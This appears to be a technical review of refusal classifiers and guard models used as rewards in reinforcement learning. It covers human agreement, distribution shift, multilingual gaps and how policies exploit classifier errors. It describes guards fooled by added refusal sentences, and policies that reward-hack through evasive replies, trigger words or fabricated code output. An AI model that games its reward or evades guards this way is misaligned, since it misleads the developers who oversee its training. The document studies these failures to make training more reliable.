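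### Comparing a classifier with the human ceiling

Quan and colleagues chose the SORRY-Bench judge, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that other researchers had fine-tuned on human refusal labels. It runs on one GPU, while GPT-4o would have required a paid call for each of about 20,000 responses. They noted that the judge's kappa of 0.80 nearly matched the 0.81 between the two annotators. Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as a ceiling, since a classifier can hardly be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other.

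But the two kappas measure different things. The annotators disagreed on 19 of the 200 responses. If the discussion settled each disagreement in favour of one annotator and changed no other labels, each annotator differed from the final labels on 9.5 responses on average. The SORRY-Bench judge differed from them on 20, about twice as many. GPT-4o differed on 12, slightly more than the average annotator, even though its kappa of 0.88 was above the supposed ceiling.

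The judge was still accurate enough for Quan and colleagues' purposes. They simulated its errors 10,000 times, and their main measure, the share of responses containing a plausible toxin, moved by no more than 1.5 percentage points. Such errors matter more in a training run. The SORRY-Bench judge wrongly flagged 13 answers as refusals and GPT-4o flagged 2, so GPT-4o looks safer for a reward that encourages refusing. The SORRY-Bench judge looks slightly better for a reward that penalises refusals, because it missed 7 of them and GPT-4o missed 10.

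An LLM judge can also be reliable on one question and poor on another. Two reviewers for *Blind Refusal* checked 200 of its judge's evaluations. On whether a response helped, deflected or refused outright, their kappas with the judge were 0.89 and 0.93, similar to the 0.88 between the two reviewers. When the same judge labelled engagement and harm, the kappas fell to between 0.50 and 0.59, because it found both more often than the reviewers did. Developers who change the question in a judge's instructions therefore need to check its agreement with people again.

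### Leaving out the disputed responses

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest agreement between a trained refusal classifier and people. Three of the researchers each labelled every response to the 450 prompts in XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar. The classifier, WildGuard, matched their consensus on 96.3 per cent of responses (kappa 0.93), while a phrase list matched it on 90.0 per cent (kappa 0.80). Pairs of researchers agreed with each other on 89.7 to 95.3 per cent of responses, so WildGuard appears to do better than people.

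However, the consensus covers only the 401 responses on which all three researchers agreed, so their agreement with each other on that set was 100 per cent by definition. The human range comes from comparisons that include disputed responses. On that wider set, WildGuard's agreement with each researcher was 88.0, 94.9 and 90.0 per cent, which is close to the human range but not above it. When Joad and colleagues used the majority label for all 450 responses, WildGuard's agreement fell to 89.5 per cent.

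The drop is large given that only 49 responses were added. WildGuard must have matched about 386 of the 401 undisputed labels and 403 of the 450 majority labels. That leaves about 17 matches on the 49 disputed responses, or roughly a third, which is worse than flipping a coin. The count is approximate because the published percentages are rounded and don't fit together exactly.

WildGuard's labels for these responses were probably not random. They matched the second researcher's labels 94.9 per cent of the time, compared with 89.7 per cent for each of the other two researchers. WildGuard and the second researcher seem to have classified refusals similarly, and the other two researchers often formed a majority that disagreed with both.

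WildGuard labelled the replies in three published examples as refusals, but the researchers were split on whether they were. In the first, a user asked where to take a friend for dinner, and the model asked what food the friend liked. In the second, a user asked how to "annihilate" bed bugs, and the model said that as an AI it couldn't give specific pest control advice, then offered general information. In the third, the model objected to a nonsensical question about olives being weaker than men.

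Joad and colleagues describe such cases as ambiguous, not as systematic classifier errors. That is fair when measuring how often a model refuses, since no label is clearly right. But WildGuard tends to label them as refusals, and it does so consistently enough for a policy to learn the pattern when the classifier is used as a reward. If the reward penalises refusals, the model scores lower for asking what food the friend likes than for naming a restaurant at random.

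Leaving out disputed responses also raises measured agreement on other tasks. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) tests sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user, and checks its LLM judge against four annotators, whose kappa with each other was 0.63. The judge's kappa was 0.70 with the annotators' majority label and 0.93 on the easier responses, where all four agreed.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* omits responses on which its two automated judges disagreed. One of the researchers labelled 100 responses, chosen mainly from the kinds most likely to cause errors. The judges agreed on 89 of these, and their label matched the researcher's on 81 of those 89 (91.0 per cent). A reward function usually has to score every response, including the 11 on which the judges disagreed. Depending on how it scored those 11, its labels would match the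 researcher's on between 81 and 92 of the 100.

In seven of the judges' eight remaining errors, the judges classified the response as a refusal and the researcher classified it as compliance.

### Published F1 scores

Developers of guard models usually report F1 on public test sets. Mistral published these scores for refusal detection, in per cent:

| Classifier | WildGuardTest | XSTest | PolyGuard |
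|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, 20B | 93.9 | 94.9 | 92.3 |
| Shieldstral, 3B | 90.3 | 94.6 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 90.1 | 92.6 | 89.3 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 88.6 | 92.5 | 89.6 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen, 7B | 87.5 | 82.1 | 83.8 |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scores highest on all three test sets. It is also the largest model in the table, and Mistral ran it at its highest reasoning setting, so using it to score every response in a training run would take a lot of compute. Shieldstral comes within 0.3 points of it on XSTest with about a seventh of the parameters. On PolyGuard, which is multilingual, Shieldstral, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are within 0.3 points of each other.

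Small gaps between classifiers' scores mean little. On XSTest, WildGuard scores 93.3 in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* and 92.5 in Mistral's table, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scores 92.6 in both. Which of the two ranks slightly higher therefore depends on the table.

F1 also doesn't show whether a classifier flags too many responses as refusals or too few. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists precision and recall separately, and all three sizes of Qwen3Guard flag too many. On WildGuardTest, the 4-billion-parameter version has a recall of 98.4 per cent and a precision of 83.3 per cent. It misses very few refusals, but the test labels count about one in six of the responses it flags as answers. Qwen's developers used this version to cap the reward for refusals, so similar errors in training would have capped the reward for some helpful answers too.

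### Why the scores don't form one ranking

These results should not all be ranked together, because even those labelled "XSTest" can use different metrics and responses. For WildGuard, Joad and colleagues report 96.3 per cent agreement, while Mistral reports an F1 of 92.5. Joad and colleagues also collected their own responses and left out the disputed ones. XSTest is a set of prompts, so each group that collects new responses to it creates a different test for a classifier.

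The share of refusals in a test set affects F1 and kappa as well as precision. In the sample from Quan and colleagues, 47 per cent of responses were refusals, and the SORRY-Bench judge had an F1 of 0.90 and a kappa of 0.80. If only 10 per cent had been refusals and the judge had made errors at the same rates, its F1 would have been 0.61 and its kappa 0.55, but its accuracy would have fallen only from 90 to 88 per cent. A judge with a kappa of 0.60 on a sample with few refusals could therefore be better than one with 0.80 on a balanced sample.

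How researchers choose a sample can matter just as much. Campbell and colleagues describe their 200 validation responses as randomly sampled, but their detector flagged half of them and only 12.2 per cent of the full set of 2,390. A simple random sample of the full set would almost never contain so many flagged responses. Perhaps they drew half of the sample from flagged responses and half from the rest. In that case, the 5 missed refusals in the sample would represent about 105 in the full set, and the detector's recall would be about 64 per cent, not 93. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell whether they sampled this way, which would also affect any attempt to correct the measured refusal rate.

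The most useful comparison for choosing a reward has classifiers label the same responses, uses the developer's own definition of refusal, and counts false positives and false negatives separately. The table from Quan and colleagues comes closest, but it covers only toxin-design prompts.

### What a policy can do with disputed replies

Even when a classifier agrees with people on well-matched test sets as often as people agree with each other, there are some replies that people can't agree how to label. These made up about 11 per cent of the responses in the study by Joad and colleagues. They add only modest uncertainty to a measured refusal rate, but a policy rewarded for refusing can produce more of them if WildGuard scores them as refusals. It could ask unnecessary questions about a harmful request, or say that it can't help and then offer some help anyway.

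WildGuard matched the majority on about 96 per cent of undisputed responses and 35 per cent of disputed ones. If training raised the share of disputed responses from 11 to 50 per cent and those rates stayed the same, overall agreement would drop from about 90 to 66 per cent.

More human labels might not help, because annotators could still disagree. Developers can instead write rules for how to treat clarifying questions, partial help and disclaimers, and have annotators follow them. They could then find the replies that WildGuard misclassifies under those rules and correct those errors before using it as a reward.

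Some responses are hard to label under any rules. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, the generation limit cut off 10 of the 48 responses in the validation sample, and the annotators' kappa on these was only 0.14. The researchers excluded them from the main comparison. Excluding cut-off responses is harder when a reward function is scoring a policy's responses during training.

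## How accuracy changes on unfamiliar text

A classifier that agrees well with people on ordinary chatbot replies can do much worse on text that differs from its training data. This problem is called distribution shift. For refusal classifiers, it helps to separate three kinds.

The most familiar cause of errors on unfamiliar text is new wording. A classifier trained on long apologies may miss a short refusal such as "Not something I do." It can usually learn such refusals from more varied examples. Errors are harder to spot when the new text calls for a different definition of refusal, because the wording may be familiar. More training data labeled under the original definition won't help.

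Text can also come from an optimiser, such as a policy in reinforcement learning, which searches for whatever the classifier scores highly. This text depends on which mistakes the classifier makes, whereas new wording and new definitions arise independently of the classifier.

### One classifier, two test sets

ProtectAI reports an F1 of 0.954 for its classifier. natong19 ran the same classifier on 5,800 other responses, half of them refusals, and got 0.372.

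| | ProtectAI's test set | natong19's test set |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.928 | 0.988 |
| Recall | 0.981 | 0.229 |
| F1 | 0.954 | 0.372 |

On natong19's test, the classifier found 664 of 2,900 refusals and wrongly flagged 8 of the 2,900 other responses. The higher share of refusals can't explain the drop in F1, because an even split would have raised F1 to about 0.985 if the classifier had kept its error rates from ProtectAI's test.

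Some of the drop probably comes from new wording. ProtectAI released the classifier in 2024, so its training data doesn't include refusals from later models. It also handles only English, so any refusals in other languages would lower its measured accuracy.

Some of the drop comes from differing definitions, because natong19's labels also count disclaimers and moralising as refusals. In one published example, a user asks for a story and the model agrees, adding that it will keep things positive and respectful. natong19's classifier gives this reply a refusal probability of 0.996. Many people would say the model complied, but a classifier that agreed with them would be marked wrong on this test. natong19 acknowledges that "we may simply have different ideas of what constitutes a refusal".

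It is hard to say how much of the gap each cause explains. Minos, the Nous Research classifier, has a recall of 0.959 on the same test. If Minos doesn't flag disclaimers and moralising, such replies can make up only about 4 per cent of the test's refusals, and the definition explains almost none of ProtectAI's low score. But Minos may flag them too. Minos may also have been used to label the test, which would inflate its score. natong19 doesn't name the classifiers used.

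People could settle the question by reading the 2,236 labeled refusals that ProtectAI's classifier missed and counting how many decline anything. The near-perfect score of natong19's own classifier doesn't settle it, because that classifier's training data closely matched the test.

The errors are very lopsided. If a developer used ProtectAI's classifier to penalise refusals, 77 per cent of the responses that natong19 labels as refusals would go unpenalised.

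### A new set of definitions

*Shieldstral* tests the effect of deliberately changing the definitions, though of harmful content rather than refusals. The researchers defined 52 categories of harm whose names and boundaries differed from those in their training data, then had language models write test passages for them. A version of the classifier trained only on public datasets had a precision of 90.8 per cent and a recall of 46.0 per cent. Like ProtectAI's classifier, it was usually right when it flagged a passage, but it missed more than half of those it should have flagged under the new labels.

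The researchers then added training passages that contrast neighbouring categories, such as physical violence and kidnapping. Recall rose to 95.0 per cent, while precision fell to 75.9 per cent. The same language models wrote the added training passages and the test passages, so some of the gain in recall could come from training on their style rather than from applying the definitions more accurately.

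### Refusal wording in harmful responses

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, looked for a more specific weakness. They started with WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard. Of its 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, 10,651 are refusals, and all of them are labeled "unharmful". They found nearly the same pattern in the training data for GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a label. Only 114 of the 19,750 refusals of harmful prompts in that data are labeled harmful.

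This pattern follows from how developers collect the training data. They often get safe responses from models that refuse harmful requests, and harmful responses from models without safety training. Few responses in it refuse and then provide the harmful content. A guard can therefore do well in training by treating refusal wording as a sign of safety, whatever the rest of the response contains. Feng and colleagues call this the refusal-cue shortcut.

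To test for it, they added a short refusal sentence to each of the 282 harmful responses in WildGuardTest, leaving the rest of the response unchanged. They repeated this with three different sentences. Five of the guards they tested give a separate refusal label, and the table shows how often that label changed from "no refusal" to "refusal".

| Guard | Changed by at least one of three sentences | Average for a single sentence |
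|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | 51.5% | 33.3% |
| GuardReasoner, 1B | 30.4% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 17.1% | 10.7% |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | 14.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 13.5% | 9.9% |

Some of these changes are arguably not errors, because the edited response does contain a refusal and some definitions count partial refusals. But the harm label should not change, because the harmful content is still there. At least one of the added sentences changed WildGuard's harm label to "unharmful" for 37.7 per cent of the responses. Three control sentences that refused nothing did so for only 0.7 per cent. WildGuard had detected 67.4 per cent of the harmful responses before the edits, so the added sentences made it miss more than half of those it had caught.

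WildGuard seems to respond to the meaning of the added sentence, not just to individual words. When Feng and colleagues cut one of the sentences down to a fragment of a refusal, the fragment changed the harm label in 4.6 per cent of cases, while the whole sentence changed it in 21.4 per cent. The part of the sentence that expressed no refusal had no effect by itself.

Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable. In each of the three model families with two sizes, the smaller model's failure rate was 6 to 7 percentage points higher on average. This matters for rewards because a smaller classifier takes less compute to run on every response.

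### Guards trained on more varied safe responses

Two of the guards were trained on the safety dataset Aegis2 or on data derived from it. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses that do more than refuse. They offer other help, explain the possible harm, or steer the conversation elsewhere. Training on these responses should make a guard less likely to treat refusal wording as the main sign of a safe response.

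On WildGuardTest, adding refusal sentences changed the two Aegis2 guards' harm labels in 5.6 and 4.9 per cent of cases, compared with 5.3 and 3.6 per cent for control sentences. Refusal wording therefore added little to the small effect of adding any sentence. This is consistent with the shortcut coming from the training data but doesn't prove it, because the guards also differ in their underlying models and the rest of their training. The larger Qwen3Guard, whose training data Feng and colleagues could not audit, was nearly as resistant, at 6.0 per cent. The comparison covers only harm detection because neither Aegis2 guard gives a refusal label.

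### Switching off part of the guard

Feng and colleagues also repaired seven of the guards without retraining them. They added an on/off switch to each attention head and each feed-forward neuron, which do most of a language model's processing. They then searched for a set of components that the guard could run without and still give its original correct labels, but that would reproduce the mistakes caused by refusal wording if only those components were on. A penalty on the number of switched-off components kept the set small.

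For most guards, the search used 300 cases in which a refusal sentence had made the guard misclassify a response, and 150 ordinary responses, half of them refusals. The final settings turned off between 0.7 and 8.6 per cent of the components. Averaged over the seven guards, the share of harmful responses that the guards missed because of refusal wording fell from 16.39 to 3.44 per cent on WildGuardTest, and from 17.00 to 4.00 per cent on BeaverTails, which the search did not use.

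Among the five guards with refusal labels, refusal F1 changed by at most 2.11 points. So a guard can lose most of the shortcut and still detect real refusals, which suggests that the shortcut and refusal detection depend on partly different components.

The F1 scores don't show, however, that the kind of error changed. WildGuard's refusal F1 rose from 88.5 to 90.2 per cent, but its recall fell from 98.0 to 93.1 per cent, so it missed about 7 per cent of refusals instead of 2 per cent. It also wrongly flagged fewer answers as refusals. These changes would make it better for rewarding refusals but worse for penalising them.

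The repair also worked less well on GuardReasoner, whose smaller version still failed on 11.7 per cent of the harmful responses. The researchers tested the repaired guards with the same three sentences they had used to find the components. A policy in training could use refusal wording that the repair doesn't cover.

### Other languages

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's refusal judgments with human labels on 100 responses in each of six languages that have little text online. Agreement (kappa) was 0.79 overall, but ranged from 0.93 in Swahili to 0.63 in Burmese. Of the judge's 45 errors, 32 were answers mistaken for refusals. The annotators worked from machine translations, so a few of these errors may be translation problems.

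Aziz and colleagues also had two guard models score the responses to their main test prompts. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B refused, according to each classifier.

| Language | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.7% | 93.0% | 97.2% |
| German | 81.3% | 88.1% | 96.9% |
| Japanese | 57.0% | 65.0% | 95.3% |
| Korean | 50.5% | 57.5% | 95.6% |

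The classifiers roughly agree on how often Llama refuses harmful requests in English, but in Korean the estimate is either about half or nearly all, depending on the classifier. PolyGuard's training data includes Korean, so the language was not new to it. The other two classifiers give similar figures, which is some evidence that PolyGuard's is wrong, but no one labelled the Korean responses by hand. The classifiers may also define refusal differently. GPT-4o-mini is instructed to count partial answers, and usually garbled or irrelevant replies, as non-refusals.

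On harmless prompts, Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o-mini disagree mostly in languages with less training data. Qwen3Guard classified 1.2 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's English responses and 26.8 per cent of its Burmese responses as refusals, while GPT-4o-mini classified 0.4 and 8.4 per cent as refusals. If GPT-4o-mini is closer to the truth, a reward signal based on Qwen3Guard would penalise many acceptable answers in Burmese.

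These disagreements are surprising because *Shieldstral 1.0* reports that most guards have about the same F1 for detecting refusals on the multilingual PolyGuard test as on the English WildGuardTest. Even WildGuard, an English-only model, scores a point higher on PolyGuard. But the paper also reports that WildGuard's F1 for detecting harmful prompts falls from 91.4 per cent in English to 33.5 per cent in Arabic.

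The way the test was built probably explains much of this. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to translate WildGuardTest into 16 languages and kept the English labels. A translated refusal usually keeps the structure of the English one, with an apology followed by a reason. The test therefore shows that classifiers can recognise English-style refusals in other languages, but not how well they classify responses that a model writes directly in Korean or Burmese. People checked the translation quality and harm labels of a sample, but not the refusal labels.

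*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), an entry in a text-analysis competition, treats refusal detection as unaffected by the language of the user's request. That is plausible when only the request changes language, but it doesn't cover responses in another language. The entry also warns that validation on familiar data may be "actively misleading" when the final test contains a deliberate shift, and that the ranking of systems can reverse. A developer who picks the refusal classifier that scores best on ordinary replies could therefore get one of the worse ones for unfamiliar text.

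### Reasoning traces

A reasoning model may consider refusing in its written thinking, called a trace, and then not refuse. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) studied this in several models using a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, to estimate at each token how strongly the model was heading towards a refusal. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the probe's score stayed high during the thinking and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer.

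Yang and colleagues showed that the same trace can come before either a refusal or compliance. They took 100 harmful requests that a model had refused, kept its original traces, and altered its internal activity while it wrote new answers. The model then complied with up to 43 of the requests.

Neither study measured how a refusal classifier labels such text. But a trace that contains arguments for refusing, followed by a helpful answer, resembles the edited responses that WildGuard mislabeled. Giving the classifier only the final answer would avoid the problem, provided the model reaches that answer before the length limit.

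### Long responses

Cutting long texts to fit a limit can distort a classifier test as well as a reward. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports this problem in its own experiment. To test safety classifiers, the researchers hid harmful passages at the beginning, middle or end of long harmless texts, with 100 texts for each position. The texts were 2,152 to 6,098 characters long, but the code cut each one to its first 1,000 characters. As a result, the classifiers scored only harmless text in all 200 cases where the passage was in the middle or at the end.

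When accuracy falls on long text, developers should therefore check what reached the classifier before concluding that it misunderstood the text.

When the same researchers used a language model to paraphrase harmful texts, it refused to paraphrase about 14 to 20 per cent of those they checked. For a version in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore, the figure was 20 to 30 per cent. This problem matters even more for refusal classifiers, because anyone who tests one on machine-reworded responses could get refusals that still carry the label "answer", and then count the classifier's correct labels as errors.

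### Text from a policy in training

All of these tests use fixed responses, whereas a policy's responses change with the classifier's scores. Even one round of selection makes errors more common among the selected answers. Suppose a classifier mistakes 2 per cent of answers for refusals, and a policy rewarded for refusing writes eight answers to a prompt. If the errors are independent, the classifier has a 15 per cent chance of mistaking at least one answer for a refusal (1 − 0.98^8). That answer would probably get the highest reward in its group. With 64 answers, the chance of at least one such error is 73 per cent.

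Repeated rounds can do far more damage. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used GRPO to train a model against a flawed automatic checker that accepted or rejected its responses. The share of responses that the checker accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. The same thing happened in all five repetitions, and each run sampled only 320 responses.

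The checker's error rate rose even though the checker stayed the same. The published figures imply that it accepted about 56 per cent of wrong responses at the start and 99 per cent at the end. The policy had produced more wrong responses and had also moved towards the kinds that the checker accepted. Estimates that hold a classifier's error rates fixed and change only the share of refusals would miss this shift.

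This checker was unusually poor, since over half of the responses it accepted at the start were wrong. A good refusal classifier would give the policy far fewer mistakes to learn from, and the change would probably take longer.

Penalties can cause the same problem. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes training setups where a detector recognises some kinds of reward hacking but not others. When the researchers penalised the hacks that the detector found, the policies ended up with a high rate of hacks that it couldn't find. A penalty on refusals could similarly remove the refusals that a classifier recognises and leave evasive replies that it misses. The measured refusal rate would then be near zero, and the classifier's recall on the remaining refusals would be very low.

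This makes a policy's text harder to prepare for than a new language or a longer response. Developers can collect Burmese refusals before training, but they can't collect the responses that a policy will write after 100 updates, because those depend partly on the classifier they choose. If they correct the classifier and start again, the policy may move towards text that triggers a different mistake. An accuracy check halfway through a run covers only the text the policy is writing then. In the unlearning runs by Balbastre and colleagues, policies came to write both refusals that the garak detector missed and other text that it wrongly counted as refusals.

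## How classifier errors shape what the policy learns

A policy can learn to trigger a classifier's errors only when the misjudged responses have something in common that training can reinforce. This can be a recognisable style, such as vague advice, that fits almost any prompt. A classifier that misjudges one such style can do more harm in training than one that makes five times as many errors on unrelated responses.

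### Errors that strike at random

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.95 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of answers, a false positive rate of 0.05. Its errors are random if the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the response is a refusal, and not on the wording. If every flagged response earns a reward of 1, a refusal earns 0.95 on average and an answer earns 0.05. The gap is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, compared with 1 for a perfect classifier. Refusing still pays better than answering, so training still makes refusals more common, but more slowly. (Whether the policy should refuse every prompt is a separate problem, which a perfect classifier wouldn't solve.)

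Youden's index, or J, is a classifier's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses J in a mathematical model of GRPO. In the model, wrong responses become rarer if J is above zero and more common if it is below zero, while at exactly zero the policy drifts without learning. As long as J is above zero, random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. A J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed compared with an error-free classifier.

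The slowdown is worse when the wanted behaviour is rare. According to their formula, the average advantage of a refusal exceeds that of an answer by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. The errors above reduce this difference from 2.0 to 1.8 for a policy that refuses half the time, but from 10 to 3.8 for one that refuses 1 per cent of the time. The reduction is larger in the second case because false positives among the many answers increase the standard deviation.

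Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8 per cent of the validation problems before training. The table shows averages over five runs of 1,410 steps.

| J | Wrong programs rewarded | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved |
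|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the theory, but training ended before the noisy runs caught up, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have reached the same final result.

In the two rows with a J of 0.3, rewarding wrong responses appears to do more damage than rejecting correct ones. The formula explains this, but only for a model that usually fails. At a success rate of 12.8 per cent, the difference in average advantage is about 0.7 when the checker rewards most wrong programs and 1.6 when it rejects most correct ones. The order reverses once the model succeeds more than half the time. A developer rewarding rare refusals should therefore worry more about answers wrongly flagged as refusals, at least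 early in training.

### Where the claim about random errors fails

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of flawed rewards, some of which support Rad and colleagues' theory. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40 per cent of questions, which gives a J of 0.2, and their Qwen model still scored 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 per cent without the flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only 30 per cent. J was 0.4 in that case, so the theory predicts slower learning, not a collapse.

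The distribution of errors also matters. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, flipping up to 15 per cent of whole groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while flipping 10 per cent of individual responses, which is where a refusal classifier's errors fall, lowered it by between 3.0 and 4.7 points.

With a KL penalty, classifier errors can permanently limit what a policy learns, rather than only slow its learning. In Rad and colleagues' theory, the policy settles where the reward's pull balances the reference model's. A lower J weakens the reward's pull, so the policy settles closer to where it started, and more training doesn't close the gap. El Mansouri and colleagues used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, and random flips lowered their models' scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. They had also switched off GRPO's clipping, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in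 a short test, so the penalty doesn't explain the whole loss.

Some of the apparent tolerance may be peculiar to Qwen models. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its score on the same mathematics test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one possibility is that Qwen had already seen the test questions. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

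All of these results come from mathematics and code. They suggest that a refusal classifier with a J of 0.90 and truly random errors would do only modest harm in most runs, but a developer can't predict how much from J alone.

### Errors tied to a style

A trained classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so its errors aren't strictly random. They can still act like random errors if the policy can't reproduce what causes them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) examined a set of unit tests that accept some wrong programs. These tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on unseen problems hardly changed, and the errors didn't become more common over 800 steps. This is probably because a wrong program that passes one problem's tests is no use on the next problem. An evasive reply is much easier to reuse. For example, "everyone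 responds to medicines differently" would fit almost any question about medicines.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors that a policy can learn to trigger. They trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check, and deliberately introduced errors into the checker. Moderate random errors mainly delayed learning. They then made the checker accept any response containing a chosen word. With an accurate checker, the model learned to solve 85.6 per cent of problems. When the word was "Certainly", the model stopped improving at 64.3 per cent, and when it was "python", the model fell to 0.6 per cent.

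The results differed because of what the models wrote along with each word. Models trained with "Certainly" opened with it and then mostly did the sum correctly. Once every response contained the word, every response earned full reward, so there was no further incentive to improve. Models trained with "python" wrote imitation code and made up its output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with "conditional advantage", the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from a perfect checker. Common triggers with a negative value led to collapse, while common triggers with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value became rarer because the reward for correct answers discouraged them.

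The checker's initial error rate did not reliably predict how training turned out. With one faulty checker, which accepted any answer within a certain distance above or below the right one, training reached a plateau. Another, which accepted near misses on one side only, made fewer errors at first but produced worse results, apparently because it led the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

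The same distinction applies to refusals. Suppose a developer rewards refusing, and the classifier counts any apology as a refusal. An apology fits naturally into a real refusal, as "Certainly" fits into a correct answer to a sum, but the policy would earn the same reward for apologising and then writing the forged sick note. If the developer instead penalises refusing and the classifier misses evasive replies, the policy can avoid the penalty by being evasive. This is closer to the "python" case, because a reply that avoids the question can't also answer it.

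Errors that withhold a deserved reward are usually less harmful than errors that grant an undeserved one, because the policy can learn to avoid them. Egashira and colleagues tried a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. Their Qwen model switched to Chinese and still learned the arithmetic. Likewise, if a classifier misses curt refusals, a policy rewarded for refusing may learn to write longer ones. If the developer penalises refusals instead, the same error rewards curt refusals.

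In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a less artificial reward. One LLM judge graded each response, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if it found a chosen style, such as self-praise or a blessing. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight combinations of style and task, starting between steps 68 and 478.

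The policy began exploiting a style sooner if the style was already common in good responses. Blessings in health advice were about equally common in good and bad responses, and their use rose sharply at step 68. Self-praise was more typical of bad responses to an instruction-following task, and its use didn't rise sharply until step 478. Three of the six cases began after step 150, where Balbastre and colleagues ended their unlearning runs, so a short run without gaming is weak evidence that a longer one would also avoid it.

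### The best policy under a KL penalty

The KL penalty limits how far a policy can move towards a misjudged style. In the simplest case, a formula gives the exact limit. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes response y, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training seeks the policy that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence. The probabilities must add up to 1, which a constant λ (a Lagrange multiplier) enforces. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

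r(y) − β [log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this derivation. The result is much older than language models, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

If one response scores d higher than another, the formula multiplies its odds relative to the other by exp(d/β). At a β of 0.04, a difference of 0.09 multiplies the odds by about 9.5, while a difference of 0.88 multiplies them by more than 3 billion.

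Suppose a developer penalises refusals by using the classifier's non-refusal probability as the reward. At the start, the policy plainly refuses 60 per cent of the time, answers usefully 39 per cent of the time and gives an evasive non-answer 1 per cent of the time. The classifier recognises plain refusals but scores evasive non-answers slightly above useful answers. The table shows the best policy for three values of β.

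| | Score | Start | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 0.02 | 60% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Useful answers | 0.90 | 39% | 94% | 80% | 30% |
| Evasive non-answers | 0.99 | 1% | 6% | 20% | 70% |
| Average score | | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Plain refusals almost disappear in every case. Weakening the penalty from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the average score by only 0.05 but cuts useful answers from 94 to 30 per cent, which is lower than before training. The policy with the highest average score is therefore the worst of the three.

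If evasive replies should count as refusals, the classifier correctly labels 99 per cent of the starting policy's responses but only 30 per cent of responses from the policy at β = 0.02. The classifier from the start of the section makes random errors on 5 per cent of responses. With that classifier, useful answers would earn an average reward of 0.95, and evasive replies and plain refusals 0.05 each. The best policy would then answer usefully more than 99.9 per cent of the time at all three values of β, even though that classifier makes five times as many errors on the starting policy's responses.

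These percentages describe a theoretical optimum, which a finite training run may not reach. The example also gives every response of a type the same score, but real scores vary within each type, and the policy would favour the highest-scoring replies.

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that GRPO doesn't lead to exactly this optimum either, because it divides by the standard deviation. As a policy concentrates on one response, the standard deviation shrinks, so the KL penalty counts for less relative to the reward. A policy trained with GRPO could therefore move further towards evasion than the table shows.

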